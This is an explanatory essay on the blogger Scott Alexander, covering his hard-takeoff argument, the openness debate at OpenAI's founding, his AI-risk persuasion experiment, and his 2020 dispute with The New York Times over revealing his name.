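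Events have since partly tested Alexander's picture of a hard takeoff. He illustrated it with an AI that is as smart as a cow on January 1 and by February 1 has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and begun building a ring around the sun. AI did help prove the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, but after years of steady progress. In early 2021 the best language models solved fewer than a tenth of the problems in a standard set of competition mathematics. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Researchers therefore had years to study weaker systems, which Alexander had feared they would not have.

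Progress wasn't slow either. Grace's respondents had expected machines to take nearly fifty years to do original high-level mathematics, but it took about ten. The draft of Alexander's "Superintelligence FAQ" reproduced in *What is superintelligence?* (2016) describes a middle category, the moderate takeoff, in which computers are still less intelligent than a smart adult in late 2065 and far smarter than Einstein in 2066. In mathematics, actual progress has been between that and the slow version. A jump could still come later, since the proposed mechanism is AI that improves AI, which a proof about prime numbers doesn't test.

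### The email in Musk's lawsuit

"Should AI Be Open?" reached OpenAI's founders just over two weeks after publication. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, emailed Musk to warn him that open-sourcing AI might make the world more dangerous. He linked to the post, which he said put some of "the more obvious points" well. The exchange appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026).

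Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, replied with an accurate summary of Alexander's argument that, if there is a hard takeoff and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk answered "Yup". Sutskever also wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit, and that it was fine not to share the science, although sharing was useful for recruitment in the meantime.

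OpenAI (2024) published the second half of Sutskever's reply in March 2024, in response to a lawsuit in which Musk accused the company of abandoning its mission. The quoted lines don't mention a hard takeoff, but the longer thread in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* does. That thread also contains the link to Alexander's post, which confirms that Sutskever was discussing it.

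Earlier messages in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show that OpenAI's founders had reservations about openness before Alexander raised them. In June 2015 Altman was already proposing a continuing discussion of what to open-source and what not to. That November he planned bylaws under which the board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Altman left these reservations out when he spoke to Levy. Alexander probably gave the founders a clear statement of a worry they already had, rather than talking them out of openness.

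The email came up again when the case went to trial in 2026. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, raised it while cross-examining Musk, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, but only to show what Musk had agreed to. He then asked whether Musk's own company, xAI, had open-sourced its advanced models, and Musk said that it hadn't but would. Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reported that the judge had told both sides to keep AI's dangers to humanity out of the trial, which ruled out a debate about hard takeoffs.

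KTVU's *Live updates* on the closing arguments give another reason for OpenAI's secrecy, that open source would speed up its competitors. That could be Alexander's worry about Dr. Amoral or an ordinary business motive, and it is hard to tell which from outside. The jury rejected the suit in May 2026 because it found that Musk had sued too late (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), so the verdict doesn't settle what OpenAI had promised about openness.

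### The persuasion experiment

For Alexander's 2016 test of persuasion, Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment* invited all readers to take part, especially those who thought AI risk was stupid. The last digit of a reader's birth date determined which of five essays he or she read:

- 0 or 1: "The AI Revolution", from the blog Wait But Why
- 2 or 3: a draft of Alexander's "Superintelligence FAQ"
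- 4 or 5: Lyle Cantor's "Russell, Bostrom, and the Risk of AI"
- 6 or 7: Michael Cohen's "Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence"
- 8 or 9: the physicist Sean Carroll's "Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation", which has nothing to do with AI risk and served as a placebo

Alexander removed the authors' names from the essays, and only about 10% of readers were fairly sure who had written the one they were given. Seventy percent said they finished it. A commenter who looked at the data counted 3,627 people in the first round and 2,347 in the follow-up a month later.

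The main question, which Alexander chose in advance, was how concerned people were about AI risk on a scale from 1 to 10. About half answered it both before and after reading. Average concern rose by about 0.5 points, and answers to more specific questions moved by similar or smaller amounts.

| How likely is it that… (1–10) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| people invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
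| it becomes superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| it becomes superintelligent within one year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI turns hostile? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| a hostile superintelligence defeats humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

The half-point is a before-and-after change, not the difference between the AI essays and the placebo, which was Carroll's essay. Alexander reported that readers of the AI essays were significantly more concerned afterward than readers of Carroll's, but he gave the size of the gap only in a chart. All five group averages were between 5 and 6, so the gap was less than a point. The four AI essays didn't differ significantly from one another. Alexander's own had, if anything, fewer readers who jumped by three points or more.

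After a month, about two thirds of the effect remained, and all four groups still scored significantly higher than the placebo group. Cantor's readers had lost more of their gain than the others, which Alexander put down to noise.

The participants were volunteers who read a blog that had been discussing AI risk for years. Only about 2% had never heard of the debate, and 60% knew it fairly well. The 38% who knew a little became 0.8 points more concerned, which wasn't clearly different from the overall average. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about complete newcomers, the main audience for an introductory essay. A commenter also wondered whether the result would hold if "someone less beloved" ran the test.

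The placebo was a bigger problem, because anyone who had signed up for a study of AI risk and got an essay about simulated universes could guess that it was the control. Alexander replied that some participants told him they couldn't see what the essay had to do with AI, but their confusion suggests they had noticed the mismatch. Readers of the other essays knew that someone was trying to convince them, and some may have raised their answers out of politeness. An essay about AI that made no case for worry would have been a better control.

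About 35% of the participants didn't come back after a month. Their absence can't explain the rise on the first day, as Alexander pointed out, but it could make the effect look more lasting than it was. Average concern fell by about 0.2 points over the month, leaving a gain of roughly 0.3. If everyone who dropped out had gone back to their original view, the average gain would be about 0.2.

An average shift of half a point could also mean that nearly everyone moved a little, or that one reader in six moved three points and the rest didn't move at all. The second possibility would matter much more to anyone hoping to recruit researchers. Alexander published the data but not that breakdown, and he didn't ask whether anyone had since given money or changed jobs.

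## The 2020 shutdown and the dispute with The New York Times

By 2020 Slate Star Codex had enough readers in the technology industry that The New York Times planned an article about it. The reporter, Cade Metz, told Alexander the piece would be mostly positive and would describe the blog as a gathering place for people in tech that had taken the coronavirus seriously early on. According to Alexander (2020), Metz also said he had discovered Alexander's surname and would print it. "Scott" and "Alexander" are the blogger's real first and middle names, and he had tried, not always carefully, to keep his last name secret.

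Late on Monday 22 June, Alexander removed all 1,557 posts and replaced them with one explaining why. He accused the Times of doxxing (publishing a person's identity or private details against their wishes). He also asked readers to complain to its technology editor, and the EA Forum post *Slate Star Codex, EA, and self-reflection* quotes his request that they be polite. About 513,000 people read his explanation, and hundreds or thousands of them emailed the editor. In *Still Alive*, Alexander later apologized for the emails and for giving the Times so little warning that his threat to delete the blog must have looked like an ultimatum.

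More than 6,000 people, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the philosopher Peter Singer, signed a petition within days asking the Times not to publish Alexander's full name. Alexander restored the posts in July, with comments switched off. In September he wrote on Slate Star Codex that he had heard nothing from the Times, that people were posting his surname all over Twitter to harass him, and that staying anonymous was "a losing battle". He had agreed with his employer to leave his job gradually.

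On 21 January 2021 Alexander published his full name himself on Astral Codex Ten. He believed the Times had dropped the article and wrote that he had no remaining quarrel with the newspaper. Metz's article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", appeared on 13 February, and Alexander replied by the next day.

Tanner Greer pointed out on his blog, The Scholar's Stage, that people in the resulting dispute were often arguing about different things. His post *The Framers and the Framed* separates the question of whether it was acceptable to name Alexander from whether the article misrepresented him. The answer to one does not settle the other, since an editor could be right to print a name even in an unfair article.

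### The argument over the name

Alexander's main professional worry was that patients who could read his daily opinions would know far too much about him. Many psychiatrists try to reveal little about themselves, so that patients can project their own fears and conflicts onto them. One of Alexander's teachers had taken a photograph of his own children home from the office after a patient asked about it.

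He also feared for his career. He had blogged under his full name in the early 2010s, and an interviewer for a psychiatry job had found the blog and asked whether it showed he was irresponsible. He did not get a training post that year. He deleted the blog, started a new one under his pen name, and was hired the following year.

The third worry was safety. Tom Chivers, a journalist who had written a book about the rationalist community, reported in UnHerd that Alexander had already faced one harassment campaign. One person had offered money for discrediting information, and another had posed as a patient and called his clinic to try to get him fired.

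Alexander later conceded much of this. In *Still Alive* he wrote that he disliked death threats about as much as anyone would, and that anonymity made him feel safe but probably wasn't necessary to keep him alive. He argued instead that the Times had misplaced the burden of proof by assuming it could name him unless he proved he was an exception, when it should have shown why the public needed his name.

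Chivers could not see why it did. He would have understood the reasoning, though not agreed with it, if the paper had been exposing a racist psychiatrist, but Metz was planning a friendly piece about a blog. In *Why is the New York Times threatening to reveal blogger Scott Alexander’s true identity?*, Jackson (2020) added that newspapers' limits on anonymity mostly exist to stop sources from making unaccountable claims about other people. They are poorly suited to cases where the pseudonymous person is the subject of the story.

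The Times had also been inconsistent about using real names. Tobias Hoonhout pointed out in National Review that earlier in 2020 the paper had profiled the socialist podcast Chapo Trap House and identified one host only as "Virgil Texas", explaining that he lived and worked under that pseudonym. So a general policy can't have been the whole reason for naming Alexander. But one case is poor evidence of political bias, and Alexander didn't allege any at the time. Four Times journalists had written to him with four different accounts of the rules, and he guessed that he had just been assigned a strict editor.

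Metz gave his side in a March 2024 interview with a rationalist blogger (ZMD, 2024, *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*). He said that influential people are worth writing about, and that reporters leave out facts about them only for a very good reason, such as real danger in a war zone. He regarded the ethics of psychiatry as Alexander's problem. He also said that he had found the name in less than five minutes, and that a newspaper fails its readers if it withholds something so obvious. Alexander had indeed published some of the blog's material in academic form under his full name.

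The five minutes are irrelevant, though, because they measure how quickly someone who knows the blog can find the surname. Alexander's precautions were meant to stop patients from finding the blog through a quick search for his surname, which they already knew. A Times article containing both the surname and the blog's name would have undone those precautions.

Metz has a stronger case when he says that subjects don't get to decide what a newspaper prints. 200-Proof Liberals (2020), a blog that sympathized with Alexander, agreed that sources should have no veto, but thought editors must weigh the likely harm in each case instead of citing a policy. The Times's standards editor, Philip Corbett, had described its practice similarly, writing in a passage quoted by The Desk (2020) that no guidelines could cover every situation and that editors had to balance privacy against telling readers what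 they know.

The Daily Beast's *The Latest Squabble Inside The New York Times* reported that some Times staff rejected the word "doxxing", arguing that doxxers reveal a name in order to encourage harassment. Nobody has shown that Metz wanted to do that, but revealing the name could have led patients to the blog whatever his motive.

In June 2020 outsiders knew little about the planned article. The Times said only that it did not comment on future articles and that it aimed to "give readers all the accurate and relevant information we can". A source told The Verge that "not a word" of the story had been written when Alexander deleted the blog. Jackson found it hard to see what Alexander's full name would add to the story, but warned that his defenders were relying on his word.

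That warning was fair about the danger to Alexander, which nobody else could assess, but less fair about the paper's intentions. Chivers wrote that Metz had emailed him too, saying that the editors wouldn't let Metz do the piece without Alexander's real name. So the lack of a draft doesn't mean that Alexander imagined the threat.

### The argument over the article

"Silicon Valley's Safe Space" presented the blog as a way to understand the people who run technology companies. Metz named several prominent readers and reported that Altman considered it essential reading among "the people inventing the future". He also wrote that its commenters "included white supremacists and neo-fascists", and that the blog had linked to the neoreactionary philosopher Nick Land's site.

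In *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander called four passages or themes misleading. The one that drew the most criticism concerned Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve* (1994), which proposed a link between race and IQ. Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself" with Murray in one post. In the next sentence, he wrote that Alexander had pointed out in another post Murray's belief that Black people are genetically less intelligent than white people.

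Each sentence can be defended on its own, but together they suggest that Alexander shared the belief. The first post was a piece on poverty from May 2016, according to the show notes for *Patrons Only*, a podcast episode about the dispute. In its paragraph on Murray, which doesn't mention race, Alexander doubted that a 55-year-old truck driver in Kentucky could learn to code, said that Murray shared his doubts, and supported Murray's solution, a guaranteed basic income.

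Alexander's reply understates his connection to Murray. He described it as agreement on an "unrelated" matter, but in the same paragraph he wrote that neither he nor Murray would attribute *all* class differences to heredity. This implies that both attribute some of them to heredity, and heredity and class are central subjects of *The Bell Curve*. The article misled readers about race, but Alexander and Murray did agree on more than a welfare policy.

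Metz told ZMD that what he wrote was true, that people could interpret it in different ways, and that Alexander and others in the community often discussed race and IQ. He said the story drew on much more reporting than it included. Readers can't check reporting he didn't print, and the literal truth of the two sentences doesn't answer ZMD's complaint, which was about what they imply. Some commenters on ZMD's interview thought Metz was right about Alexander's views and had merely cited the wrong evidence. Others replied that a reporter with better evidence should have used it. One noted that Alexander, in his statement, attacked the citation without giving his own view of the question, although he did call Murray's views on race offensive.

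The other three complaints are less involved:

- Metz wrote that Alexander had compared some feminists to Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Alexander said he had meant a specific group whom he accused of bullying people until they were suicidal. By 2017 he had crossed the sentence out and asked people to stop quoting it out of context.
- He denied being a bad ally to women in tech. He had argued that most of the gender gap arises by high school, before companies hire anyone, and that men and women do not differ in average ability.
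- Metz linked him to right-wing figures such as the investor Peter Thiel. Alexander said he had met Thiel once, at a party, and exchanged about two sentences with him. He added that he was a Democrat who had voted for Biden.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had spent many hours helping Metz, listed fourteen objections to the article. In *A grand anticlimax*, Aaronson (2021) thought it contained no false statements but kept insinuating bad motives. In Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says*, Robby Soave points to what looks like a false statement. Metz wrote that a memo by James Damore, a Google engineer, blamed the shortage of women in technical jobs on biological differences, "not anything else", but Damore had written that such differences "may in part explain" it.

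Matthew Yglesias objected in his newsletter, Slow Boring, that Metz had shown that some technology executives read the blog and that it contained views progressives dislike, and had then invited readers to conclude from this that Silicon Valley was racist and sexist. Yglesias also thought Metz had missed more provocative material, such as a post in which Alexander calculated that the bus fare people spent getting to Black Lives Matter protests could have saved ten times as many Black lives as the protests if donated to a malaria charity.

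Some commentators were less critical of the Times. Boing Boing's *Silicon Valley investor called for far right mob to harass vulnerable journalists* (2021) described the far right's ties to technology leaders as a serious subject, but Slate Star Codex as a tenuous way into it. The Scholar's Stage named Elizabeth Spiers, Will Wilkinson and Elizabeth Sandifer as writers on the Times's side, and judged Spiers's case the most compelling.

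### Neoreaction and the comment threads

Alexander's published work makes it hard to believe that he was a neoreactionary. In 2013 he wrote a long explanation of the movement's ideas and then "The Anti-Reactionary FAQ", a much-cited rebuttal that disputes its claims that modern societies are in decline and that kings governed better. Chivers wrote that people had read the explanation and decided that Alexander was a neoreactionary himself. Besides the FAQ, Alexander also wrote an answer to Land in "Meditations on Moloch".

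The FAQ is a weaker answer to the charge that he gave neoreactionaries a hearing. He rebutted them at length because he thought their arguments deserved it, and journalists have since cited his essays as explanations of the movement, so he probably introduced it to many people. Two of his defenders, Aaronson and Soave, excused the link to Land by wrongly saying that it came before Land turned to neoreaction. Land published "The Dark Enlightenment", one of the movement's founding texts, in 2012, the year before Slate Star Codex began.

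A more serious possibility is that the blog drew readers toward the far right. Kelsey Piper, a journalist and rationalist, said she had suggested that Metz test this using Alexander's annual surveys or traffic to right-wing sites. In the article, Metz wrote that she had said he needed to "prove statistically which side was right". He told ZMD that he had checked everything with her before publication and that she objected only afterward.

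Her suggestion was a good one. The 2017 survey figures support Metz's description of the comment threads more than his description of the blog, since the most frequent commenters were well to the right of the readers who never commented. The figures can't show whether anyone's politics changed. Aaronson said that Alexander had talked some readers out of voting for Trump, but he gave no numbers.

Noahpinion's *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists* raised a different objection in 2021, noting that technology leaders had supported Black Lives Matter and banned Trump from their platforms. That evidence is now out of date because Musk and several other technology leaders backed Trump in 2024, though nobody has traced their choice to a blog.

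### What the article reported about AI risk

Metz reported that DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, shared the rationalists' belief that AI could turn against humanity, and therefore felt they were among the only people prepared to build AI safely. He described Yudkowsky as a "polemicist and self-described AI researcher".

Aaronson complained that this made a concern for safety sound sinister, and that Metz had left out recognized experts, such as Stuart Russell, who credit Yudkowsky with a central role in the field. The omission matters because readers could think that only amateurs were worried. But the sentence about DeepMind is important because it shows that fear of AI did not stop these people from building it, and gave them a reason to want to build it first.

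Metz was also right about the blog's reach. In 2024 he pointed out to ZMD that Slate Star Codex appeared in OpenAI's response to Musk's lawsuit. When he wrote the article, the public did not yet know that Hassabis had sent Musk one of Alexander's posts.

### What the dispute changed

The dispute brought Alexander a great deal of attention, but no source measures whether it gained or lost him readers. He also lost a five-figure sum in advertising and donations. He later moved to Substack, the newsletter company, which made him an offer he called "extremely generous". Commenters on ZMD's interview disagreed about whether he would have moved without the dispute, and one guessed that only a small minority of his subscribers had come because of the Times.

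The EA Survey provides only weak evidence of the shutdown's effect. The share of respondents who had first heard of effective altruism through the blog was lower in 2022 than in 2019 and had rebounded by 2024. But the survey includes people who joined the movement long before 2020, so it can't isolate the effect of a seven-month break.

It is unclear how much harm the loss of anonymity did. People called Alexander's clinic to try to get him fired, and he quit his job there, although he thought his own protest had drawn much of the attention. Some commenters on the interview concluded that his fears had been exaggerated, since he ended up better off. Others answered that he had avoided worse harm by quitting and taking security precautions first.

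Nobody seems to have measured relations with the press either. Rationalists were wary of journalists before 2020. When Chivers was finishing his book, one of them offered to bet that it would be a hatchet job. Alexander took the bet and won $1,000 for charity. The dispute gave wary rationalists better evidence for their distrust. Aaronson first wrote that he would talk to Metz again, then changed his mind after reading his commenters' arguments. In 2024 ZMD said that people in his circles advised against talking to journalists, though some of them meant only Metz. He and others he knew thought two New Yorker articles about the community, from 2020 and 2024, were much fairer.

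Metz and ZMD were still arguing in August 2025, after Metz published his article "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion". In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven* (2025), ZMD objected to the phrase "near-religious concerns" and to Metz's remark, in an audio commentary, that predictions of human-level AI were "an argument based on faith". Metz said that nobody knew how to get from existing systems to ones that could destroy humanity, and that ordinary readers needed to understand that gap. ZMD replied that an uncertain argument is not a leap of faith, and cited measurements showing that AI could complete steadily longer tasks. Metz answered that trends sometimes stop. That is true, but a forecast from measured trends is still different from faith, and this trend has not stopped since.

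Other journalists have continued to talk to rationalists. In 2025 Kevin Roose of the Times interviewed Kokotajlo about "AI 2027", the scenario Alexander helped write. In 2026 Harper's Magazine published a piece by Sam Kriss, who had met Alexander and found him "almost comically gentle".
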